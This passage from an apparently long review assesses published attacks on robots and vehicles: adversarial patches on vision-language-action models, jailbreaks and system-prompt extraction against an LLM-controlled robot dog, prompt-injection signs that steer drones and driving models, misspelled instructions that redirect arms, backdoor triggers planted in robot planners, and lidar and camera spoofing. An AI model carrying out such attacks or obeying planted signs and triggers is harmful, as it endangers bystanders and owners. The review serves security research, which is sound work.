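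Real grids and pipes are nonlinear, and Liu and colleagues accept that their attack may have limited effect on large grids for this reason. In a linear system, *a* = *Hc* works whatever the state is, but in a nonlinear one the right false signal depends on the current state, which the attacker must therefore know. Nonlinearity may not protect much against modest changes. Flow through a water pipe grows roughly as the pressure difference to the power 0.54. To fake a rise in that difference from 0.6 to 0.8, the attacker should raise the flow reading by 0.128. A straight-line approximation gives 0.137, and ordinary meter noise could easily hide the 0.009 difference.

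**Access to several sensors at once** is hard to get for someone who has to open locked cabinets in different substations, and much easier for someone inside the network. An intruder on the water works' SCADA server could rewrite every reading that the operator sees. But they could often change the target level as well, which takes no knowledge of *H*. The extra mathematics is worthwhile mainly for a state, or perhaps a dishonest supplier, that wants the plant to run wrongly for weeks without anyone noticing.

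## Laboratory experiments on robots and drones

Randomised smoothing provides no guarantee about a sticker on a wall, so researchers have had to measure how stickers, signs and altered instructions affect a robot's behaviour. Most recent experiments use vision-language-action models that anyone can download, such as OpenVLA, Pi0 and RDT. Such a model takes a camera image, outputs a short movement, and repeats this with a new image until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time.

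Experiments usually start in a simulator. A common choice is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, that a computer can repeat thousands of times. On a real robot arm, someone has to put the bowl back after every trial, so hardware tests cover fewer tasks, sometimes only one.

### Patterns that the camera sees

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes the first patch attacks on these models, using both edited images and physical patches. The method searches for a pattern that makes the robot's movements differ as much as possible from normal.

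An attacker can't know exactly how the camera will see a patch. The arm moves, the light changes, and some cameras ride on the robot's wrist. The attacker therefore designs the patch for many views at once, by looking for the pattern *p* that maximises

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*vᵢ*(*p*)))

Here *vᵢ*(*p*) is the *i*-th of *N* camera images, with the pattern *p* pasted in as it would look from that angle and distance and in that light. *f* is the movement the model then chooses, and *L* measures how far it departs from the normal one. A computer scores a first pattern on many images, changes it slightly in the direction that raises the average score, and repeats. An attacker with white-box access can calculate that direction from the model's equations, while one with black-box access has to estimate it by trying slightly different patterns and comparing the results, which takes far more queries.

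Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put such a pattern on a ball of 3 cm radius and placed it on the table among the robot's objects. Their attacker can't see inside the model but can run it in a simulator as often as needed. The search for a pattern took about a week on one high-end graphics processor. They tested Pi0 and RDT on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with ten random seeds per task. They chose these tasks from a set of 50 because the models were good at them. With the ball in view, the arms strayed from their paths, shook and missed their grasps.

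The paper reports that the ball cut success rates by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. On a tidy table, Pi0's average success rate fell from 77% to 37%, a loss of about half its successes. In cluttered scenes with changing light, it fell from 36% to 2%, a smaller drop in percentage points but a loss of nearly all its successes. A ball with a radius of 5 cm reduced success less than the 3 cm one because the larger ball was often partly outside the camera's view.

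*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sees only the first frames of a robot's run, because someone in a hospital corridor, for example, can't film the whole task before designing the patch. The attacker also needs access to some of the model's internals, especially its attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. The method places the patch where attention is strongest, then adjusts its pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path curve sharply.

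When created from 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail in an average of 81% of simulated runs across four groups of tasks, with 1,000 runs per group. When created from 10 frames, it caused failures in 59% of runs. The patch was least effective in short tasks with tightly constrained movements, because the arm had time to correct small errors.

An attacker gains a lot from seeing the whole run. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that one method from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* made OpenVLA fail in every simulated run when the attacker had access to the model's internals and the correct movements. When Wang and colleagues gave the same method 30 frames and a limited number of optimisation rounds, it caused failure in 59% of runs.

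They also tested their own patch on a real robot arm, printing it as an 18 cm square and placing it on a stand facing the overhead camera. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 36 of 50 trials without the patch and in 6 of 50 with it. In a second task, moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another, successes fell from 29 to 4.

Most adversarial patches look like coloured noise, and a person would probably notice an 18 cm square of it beside a robot. Han and colleagues address this with a diffusion model, a type of AI that generates realistic pictures. It keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture while a search adjusts it to steer the robot towards a movement of the attacker's choice, such as standing still. The white-box and black-box versions of the method are both called DURA. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the movements that the model chooses. By default, the search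 uses 204,800 queries for each patch. An attacker could not run that many on a hospital's robot without attracting attention, but could run them at home on a downloaded copy of the same model.

In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 86.0% of runs with these black-box patches, and in 79.3% when Han and colleagues prepared the patch on a version of the model trained on recordings of real robots. It failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place. Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they brought it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to freeze, but they tested only one task and reported no success rate.

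Studies of these attacks usually count every failed run as a success for the attack, including runs the robot would have failed anyway. A fairer measure is the proportional drop in the robot's success rate, 1 − *s*ₐ/*s*₀, where *s*₀ is the success rate without the attack and *s*ₐ is the rate with it.

| Attack and model | Setting | Success without attack | Success with attack | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
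| Ball, Pi0 | Simulation, tidy table | 77% | 37% | 52% |
| Ball, Pi0 | Simulation, cluttered | 36% | 2% | 95% |
| Ball, Pi0 | Real robot, five tasks | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| Ball, RDT | Simulation, tidy table | 60% | 27% | 54% |
| Ball, RDT | Simulation, cluttered | 33% | 2% | 94% |
| Ball, RDT | Real robot, five tasks | 43% | 18% | 59% |
| Partial-view patch, OpenVLA | Real arm, bottle | 72% | 12% | 83% |
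| Partial-view patch, OpenVLA | Real arm, toy tiger | 58% | 8% | 86% |
| Natural-looking patch, OpenVLA | Simulation, black-box | 76.5% | 14.0% | 82% |
| Harmless picture, OpenVLA | Simulation | 76.5% | 60.5% | 21% |

The harmless picture alone reduced OpenVLA's successes by a fifth. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test with an ordinary ball or poster, so some of the harm they measured may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the harm, given how large their losses are.

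The ball disrupted the real robot about as much as it disrupted the simulated one at the tidy table, although Yang and colleagues don't give the number of hardware trials. So these attacks may not weaken when they move from a simulator to a laboratory bench. Most of the conditions that favoured the attacker in simulation are still present on the bench. The type of robot and the model are the same, and a researcher puts the object where the cameras will see it.

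### Talking a robot into it

Jailbreaks also work on robots that take orders through a language model. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes RoboPAIR, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, and its use on the Unitree Go2, a robot dog on sale since 2023. The researchers first extracted the dog's system prompt, the standing instructions for its language model. They then ran the search offline, on OpenAI's model with those instructions, and spoke the resulting prompts to the dog through its phone app. The dog generally refused a direct order to enter a forbidden zone, but simple rewordings often got it to go in.

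This attacker already has access to the owner's app and may well be the owner. They can often steer the robot manually, so a jailbreak adds most to what they can do when the language model is the only way to command the robot or when the manufacturer relies on the model's refusals to prevent misuse.

Jailbreaks written for chatbots worked poorly on robots. *BadRobot* (2024) tested 100 of them, of five types, on language models acting as robot controllers. Plain harmful requests succeeded 25% of the time, compared with between 1% and 14% for the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks conflicted with the model's assigned role, so it might accept the harmful request but then stop acting as a robot. This supports the warning from Xing and colleagues that a robot's model has to produce something executable. Three attacks designed for robots succeeded 83%, 66% and 65% of the time.

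Much stronger language models have since replaced the ones in these two papers, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Signs that give orders

An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need the app. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied an outsider who can't touch the vehicle or break into its computers, but can hold up a sign or paint a message on their own roof. The attack is black-box, but it makes the generous assumption that the attacker knows the system prompt. The attacker can also query the same language model beforehand.

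The experiments used three tasks. One drone had to pick a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a particular police car, and a driving system called DriveLM had to decide what a car should do at a crossing. The models making the decisions were GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

Signs that simply gave an order often failed. In two examples, DriveLM identified pedestrians crossing and correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to move. When Burbano and colleagues kept the wording of one of those signs but changed its colours, the car drove on. Their method therefore first has a second language model propose short phrases and learn from those that fail, then uses an optimiser to test combinations of phrase and colour on many images.

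The wording of the text affected the attack's success more than its appearance did. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded on 6% of images, while well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded on 26%. Optimising both raised the rate to 73%.

Here too, designing for many views made the sign work more often in new scenes. A sign optimised for one landing scene worked 84% of the time in that scene but only 48% in new ones. A sign optimised for many scenes worked 73% of the time in those scenes and 71% in new ones.

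The signs fooled GPT-4o in 72.8% of landing cases and 81.8% of driving cases on the images the search had used. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for the police-car task, but its detailed results give 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on new images and on photographs from a small real car.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
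|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The attack's success rate against InternVL in the driving task overstates the sign's effect. The model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

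In the real-car test, a second robotic vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues scored the command that the model gave for each photograph, although they describe success as making the car drive into the other vehicle. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but its command was to proceed, with the explanation that the sign suggested it was safe.

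Researchers also tested the landing task in complete simulated flights. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-strewn roof, it went to that roof in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

GPT-4o, the more capable model, was easier to fool, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Newer models read text even better. This might make them more vulnerable, or they may be better at judging which signs to obey, but these results don't show which. A vehicle needs to understand some signs, such as a handwritten one held up by a road worker, so ignoring all of them isn't a good defense. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a bystander might see one without understanding it.

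### A few wrong letters

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) changed a few characters in a robot's existing instruction. The altered text didn't mention the attacker's goal, and a person would still read it as the original command. In their main example, the instruction tells the robot to put a bowl on the stove, but the arm puts it on a plate.

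Making a robot carry out an attacker's task is harder than making it fail. The arm has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, carry it and let go in the right place, and it rereads the altered instruction at every decision. Each movement also changes the next camera image. The attacker therefore tests a candidate instruction by running the robot on it, collecting the resulting images, and checking whether the robot's movements resemble those it would make if openly told to do the attacker's task.

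Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result can miss. Let *d* be the distance between where the attacked run ends and where a run that achieves the attacker's goal would end. After *K* decisions,

*d* ≤ *L* Σ *α*ᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ *εₖ*

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *K* − 1. The mismatch between the two movements at decision *k* is *εₖ*, *L* measures how strongly a movement changes the scene, and *α* is the factor by which a small deviation can grow from one decision to the next. If *α* is 1.1 and the run has 20 decisions, a mismatch at the first decision counts about six times as much as one at the last. An attacker therefore needs the altered instruction to work from the start. The proof assumes that small deviations have small consequences, which is doubtful at the moment when a gripper either catches the rim of a bowl or misses it.

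In simulation, the attack redirected nine models in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases, typically by changing two to five characters. These rates include only cases in which the robot could already do both the original task and the attacker's. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task when directly ordered to in only 69.4% of cases, so its attack rate of 91.8% amounts to at most about 64% of all cases tried. The same adjustment lowers the rate for the newer model Pi0.5 only from 97.5% to about 89%, because a more competent robot can carry out more of the attacker's tasks.

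The attack works mainly through the misspelled destination. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced Pi0.5's internal signals for that word with those from the correct spelling, the first movements no longer headed for the attacker's target. Replacing the signals for other words, such as "bowl", had little effect.

The hardware test used a small robot arm, three models and 20 tasks, with 15 trials for each task and type of instruction. The researchers searched for the altered wording by testing instructions on the arm itself, and they reset the objects by hand. The arm reliably carried out the original tasks when given the normal instructions, but its success rate on them fell sharply with the altered ones.

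It is less clear who could use this attack. The hospital's robot receives its orders through the fleet's cloud account, and an intruder who can edit them there could send the robot somewhere else without this attack. Changing only a few letters would help hide the tampering, though, because anyone who read the log afterwards would see the right order with a typing mistake.

### Backdoors planted in training

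An attacker who helps to train a robot's model barely needs to change the instructions the robot later receives. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a robot's task planner, the component that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. The attacker either supplies the training data for a small add-on that adapts a large language model to one kind of robot, or has access to the service that trains the add-on. The attacker can't alter the language model itself, which sits on a central server. A kitchen-robot company might plausibly buy the data or the training service from another company.

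The add-on is a short series of learned numbers that goes in front of every request. Al Nahian and colleagues trained it on a mix of normal examples and examples that paired a trigger word with a harmful plan. They used an optimiser to pick the triggers. With 10 arbitrarily chosen triggers, the planner produced the harmful plan for as many as 71.6% of requests containing some other unusual word, which would soon expose the backdoor. With optimised triggers, the figure was 2.5%.

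A trigger produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases on seven openly available language models. Without a trigger, the planners behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. In the only physical demonstration, a user asked a robot to serve an apple and included the trigger. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

The attacker still needs someone to say or type the trigger. This is hard for a remote criminal to arrange but feasible for a supplier who also has a maintenance link or an accomplice on site.

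A backdoor's effect also depends on which part of the model's output it changes. A control program executes the planner's steps, so a harmful step can go straight to the arm. A backdoor that altered only the model's explanation of its plan might never move a motor, because the control program doesn't use the explanation. Explanations and commands can conflict, as in the sign experiments with the small car, where GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a collision but its command was to drive on. An operator who checks only the explanations could miss a backdoor that changes the commands, or raise an alarm over one that doesn't affect the robot's actions.

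Other researchers have put the backdoor in the vision-language-action model itself, which produces no written plan to check. Wang and colleagues cite BadVLA, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, as an example.

### Bad plans, bad movements and missing safety layers

These papers all report an attack success rate, but they define success differently. In MuTRAP, an attack succeeds when all the harmful steps appear in a written plan. The sign attack on the small car succeeds when the model gives the wrong command for a photograph. The patch attacks succeed when a robot fails its task, and the altered instructions succeed when they make it complete a different one.

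Robots' plans can often fail when carried out. Al Nahian and colleagues ran harmless plans from five of their attacked planners in a household simulator, and the plans reached their goals in an average of 44.5% to 70.7% of runs, depending on the model. If harmful plans fail as often as harmless ones, an attack that produces a harmful plan nearly 100% of the time would lead to a completed harmful act in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. That is still a serious result for a kitchen robot, but a ranking of attacks shouldn't compare rates of harmful plans with rates of completed harmful acts.

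The patch papers count an attack as successful if the arm fails its task, for example by freezing or missing a bottle, even if the failure would do no harm. In a warehouse, such a failure would mean a delay and a call to the maintenance team. Freezing could be dangerous if the robot were holding something heavy over a person, but none of these experiments tested that.

Each attacker in these experiments starts with something that a passer-by normally lacks, such as a copy of the model, the system prompt, control over the text of the order or a role in training the model. A copy of the model is the easiest of these to get. If a manufacturer builds its robot on OpenVLA, anyone can prepare a patch on the public version. The manufacturer will usually have trained the model further on its own data, which may weaken the patch. The 79.3% that Han and colleagues report for a patch prepared on a differently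 trained OpenVLA suggests that a patch can survive such a change, but it is weak evidence about a robot with different cameras and a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

This partly explains why such attacks are common in laboratories and hard to find elsewhere. The researcher has the model, chooses the task, places the patch and can try again with a better one, whereas a passer-by has only one robot to attack and may get only one attempt.

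*Safety layers.* None of the reports on the 2025 and 2026 hardware experiments describes a test against a separate safety layer. The closest equivalent was a person who stood beside the robot arm used by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, ready to stop it if it left its workspace or hit the table. For the small car, even a basic distance sensor that cut the motor would probably have prevented the collision, regardless of the language model's output about the sign. Adding one would have cost very little and made the experiment much more informative about the risk.

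The altered instructions would be harder to stop this way, because an arm that puts a bowl on a plate instead of on a stove still moves at normal speed, stays inside its workspace and touches nothing it shouldn't.

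## Tests on the sensors and perception of road vehicles

A car at 60 km/h covers almost 17 metres a second, so an attacker at the roadside has only a few seconds to fool it. In that time, the car's software analyses dozens of camera images and laser scans. Most published results are weak evidence of whether an attack would work under these conditions. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that most relied on recorded data or simulation.

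### How a car builds its picture of the road

A camera records a flat image, and a neural network marks each object in it with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Cars that rely on cameras alone estimate depth by projecting the images from several cameras onto one map of the ground around them.

Lidar measures depth directly. For each laser pulse, it calculates the distance

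*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time between pulse and echo. The echo from an object 20 metres away returns after 133 billionths of a second. Many such measurements in different directions form a point cloud, in which software looks for groups of points that could be a car or a person.

A false pulse that reaches a lidar sensor 10 billionths of a second before the real echo makes a point appear 1.5 metres too close. An attacker can add an object by creating enough false points in a plausible shape, or hide one by overpowering its echoes with stronger pulses, which scatter its points to other distances. Against a camera, an attacker can add an object by projecting a picture of a sign, or hide one with an adversarial patch. An attacker can also make an object seem to move. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on the attacker's car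 that shifts the car's apparent position as the viewing angle changes. The victim's software wrongly detects that the car is cutting in, and brakes.

Many cars combine data from cameras, lidar and radar, a process called sensor fusion, and the rule for combining the data affects which attacks are easy. If a car brakes for anything that either its camera or its lidar detects, an attacker can add a fake object by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a real one. If the car brakes only for objects that both detect, the reverse is true. Only six of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attacked sensor fusion.

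### Early attacks on signs, lanes and lidar

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that made object detectors miss it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car on the road. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers projected traffic signs that a car's camera system took for real ones. All these attacks change what a detector recognises, whereas Burbano and colleagues used signs to give instructions to a language model.

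Lane markings were another early target. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes how Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed road-surface patches that made an automatic lane-centring system steer the vehicle out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

The first lidar attacks recorded a pulse and sent it back late, which produced ghost walls at a range of about a metre. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tried this method on the complete perception system of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and none of the false returns created an obstacle. A real car seven metres away returns many more points, over a much wider angle, than the false signal did. Later attackers shaped their false points to suit the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous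 Driving* (2020) aimed to place a fake vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, which in Apollo's simulator can make a fast car brake hard.

Researchers have since found several other ways to attack the sensors. *AD²* (2026) lists sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across it. Such interference can also disturb a lidar's circuits, according to *PhantomLiDAR* (2025). *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used only ordinary mirrors to redirect a lidar's laser beams, which made it detect objects that were not there or miss real ones.

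### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, nobody had shown a lidar attack on a car at normal road speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented in 2025, lists eight earlier physical experiments. Among these, the fastest target was moving at 5 km/h and the longest range was 15 metres.

The researchers' own roadside device has an infrared camera that finds the lidar by its laser light, a motor that keeps the device aimed at it, and lasers that send the false pulses. A person drove the target car along a private road at up to 60 km/h while the device attacked it from as far away as 110 metres. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the researchers tried to erase them from the lidar data. They made four runs at each speed.

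They tested two recent commercial lidars. Lidar B has pulse fingerprinting, a pattern in its pulses that helps it reject light from other lidars, so the researchers used a modified attack on it. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures for no attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar A, no attack | Lidar A, attack | Lidar B, no attack | Lidar B, attack |
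|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The result for lidar A is therefore serious, because the pedestrian stayed hidden until it was almost too late to stop. For lidar B, the attack made no difference at distances of 20 to 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without it. That miss rate is a poor baseline for judging either the attack or the fingerprinting.

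Adding false objects at speed worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. The device placed about a thousand false points 20 to 30 metres in front of the car. Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which blocks this method.

Sato and colleagues also tested whole drives with a small research vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers kept the speeds low because of the short test road and the risk of damage, and give no success rate for these drives.

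Sato and colleagues think an attack could very likely cause a crash at higher speeds. That is plausible for a vehicle like theirs, which detected obstacles by grouping nearby points from one lidar. This method uses no learned model, so better training wouldn't have helped. A robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radar is harder to attack. Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker could use several devices at once, but they say even one is expensive. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in highly automated cars, and they accept that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

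Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, as satellite-navigation spoofing does. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes that the target vehicle follows a fixed route, as an autonomous bus does, and locates itself by lidar alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made such attacks more effective in cities and indoors, where many distinctive surfaces had previously helped vehicles determine their position. They also found that checking the lidar results against motion sensors, which most autonomous vehicles already have, detects the attack accurately.

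### Camera attacks on maps and planners

Some cars use a model to draw the edges of the road from camera images as they drive. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models with near-infrared light, which people barely see but many camera sensors detect. A light beside a fork can hide the start of a turn, so the model draws a straight road.

One light often failed because the model could still predict the turn from the other edge of the road. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second light to disrupt detection of that edge too. They tested the attack on 100 recorded scenes that previous researchers had picked for their uneven road layouts. Without an attack, the predicted map made a valid destination unreachable in 26% to 27% of cases. The figure was 40% to 44% with one light and 51% to 55% with two.

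In a second version of the attack, the lights made a turn appear closer than it was. The share of cases with unsafe planned paths rose from 10–14% to 30–33%, although the models' average map accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. Measures of perception can therefore understate an attack's effect as well as overstate it, because a small error at a junction matters more than a large one on an empty verge.

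The field test provided much weaker evidence. A research vehicle drove at no more than 10 km/h, using cameras without infrared filters. The lights distorted the map as intended, but the vehicle's computer only recorded the images, so the distorted map never affected its driving. Hu and colleagues give no success rate for this test.

Using a well-known car can also make an experiment look more realistic than it is. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tried to use chalk marks on a closed road to make a map model miss road edges or detect false ones. A Tesla Model 3 carried the camera on its roof, but the researchers ran a publicly available map model on the footage, not Tesla's driving software.

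*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a path. On one recorded drive, the patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, but it never made them leave the road or drive the wrong way. The planners crashed in one of every six cases even without an attack, so they are far from ready for the road, and the result is weak evidence about cars on sale.

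*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested an attack over a complete journey. The attacker drove in front of the victim's vehicle and displayed changing patterns to lead it to another destination. This worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator. The physical test used a small model car.

### Printed signs and cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested previously published attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which results came from which car.

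All four cars used a camera to recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and car 2 both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden a real printed sign from models other than the one used to design the attack. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They designed one version of each attack on each of two public models and tried both versions on all five functions, running each of the 30 combinations three times. They drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

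In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, it worked in all three runs, hiding the stop sign from car 2.

| Attack | Success on other models, as first published | Combinations that fooled a car on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

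The attack by Jia and colleagues had the best published record, including a reported success against a commercial car whose model they did not name. It did worst here, fooling none of these four cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

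**Memory for signs.** To find a reason for the failures, the researchers showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the sign every time. They kept it in memory until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. Car 1 did not keep signs in memory this way.

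This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single clear view is enough for the car to remember it. It makes adding a false sign easier for the same reason. Suppose the car has *m* chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the attack works on each with probability *x*. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = *xᵐ*

chance of adding a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding an object succeeds 3% of the time and adding one succeeds 97% of the time. A paper that averaged its results over single images would report 50% for both.

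Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to rescore the three hiding attacks, this time with white-box access. The stickers from Eykholt and colleagues hid the stop sign in all images taken from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Their average success rate was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% once the score accounted for memory. The rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1% for the attack from Zhao and colleagues, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the one from Jia and colleagues.

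Memory can't be the whole explanation, because car 1 had no memory and resisted every attack, while car 2 had memory and was the only car fooled. The formula also treats each chance as independent. In the tests, every combination worked either in all three runs or in none, which suggests that a given sticker tends to succeed or fail throughout the approach. If so, hiding is easier than the formula implies.

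The low speed probably also favoured the cars. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it, the car has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate on each chance would hide the sign throughout 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The tests also covered only attacks that hide signs, although the researchers' analysis found that adding a false sign is easier.

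### From a wrong image to a wrong drive

If a patch on a parked car makes an approaching car's camera software miss the parked car in 70% of images, several things may still prevent a crash.

Driving software tracks objects, so a parked car stays in its list for a while after each detection. If the tracker keeps objects for three seconds and receives ten images a second, a patch meant to hide the car has to cause 30 misses in a row. If the patch causes a miss in 70% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of that for any given 30 images is about 1 in 44,000. Real misses tend to come in runs, which raises the chance. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a 2023 study in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the complete driving system.

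Other sensors may also detect the parked car. A second review with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), sets out when hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision. The attacked car must trust its lidar over its other sensors, and the attack must run almost without interruption until the object is close.

A stored map can supply the location of a stop sign or a fork when the camera misses it, but not that of a parked car or a pedestrian. It also helps only cars that use maps this way. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands in the US that offer sign recognition, and the official material for 12 of them mentions only cameras.

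Finally, the planner leaves a safety margin. If the vehicle passes parked cars at a distance of one metre, an error of 30 centimetres in their estimated position does not cause a collision. If the error is larger, automatic emergency braking or an alert driver may still prevent one. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that earlier studies had largely ignored these two safeguards, and built a simulation platform that includes them.

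Car 2 still failed to display the stop sign. One of the two rebuilt versions of the stickers from Eykholt and colleagues fooled it in all three runs, although the stickers had worked on other academic models only 18.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues can't tell why from outside the system, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms or may still be using an older model.

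The overall success rate of 6.67% is an average across the published attacks and cars tested, so it is a poor guide to the risk for owners of car 2, on which two of the six stop-sign patches worked. An attacker can choose the target and rent the same model beforehand to find out which patch works. However, the patches that worked only removed a symbol from the car's display. The driver could still see a stop sign with stickers on it, and the researchers did not test whether any car would have driven through the junction.

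### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use a production vehicle running its own software, on a closed track and at the speeds people drive when using the function. It would measure the whole drive, including whether the car stopped, how hard it braked and how close it came to the obstacle. The researchers would also drive the same route with no attack and with a harmless sticker, and report every failed attempt.

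Tests with few runs also leave an attack's success rate uncertain. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 10%. Wang and colleagues calculate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours per car, during which the daylight would change and affect the results. Khan and colleagues suggest controlled test-track studies, or experiments that connect a car's real hardware to simulated surroundings.

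The two most informative experiments each meet part of this standard. Wang and colleagues tested production cars and reported their failures, but they measured only what the car's display showed at 5 mph. Sato and colleagues measured whether a vehicle hit something, but they used a research vehicle moving at walking pace. Manufacturers already have the cars, the tracks and access to the software, so they could run the full test for much less money than a university could.

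## Security examinations of robots and vehicles on sale

Outsiders can examine the software around a machine's AI much more cheaply than they can test the AI itself on a track. They buy a robot and look for mistakes in that software. They usually find ones that are also common in websites and office networks: a service that requires no login, a credential that works on many machines, or a cloud account with no check on who owns the robot. An attacker who exploits one of these mistakes can command the robot as its owner would, without having to fool its camera.

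### How researchers examine a robot they have bought

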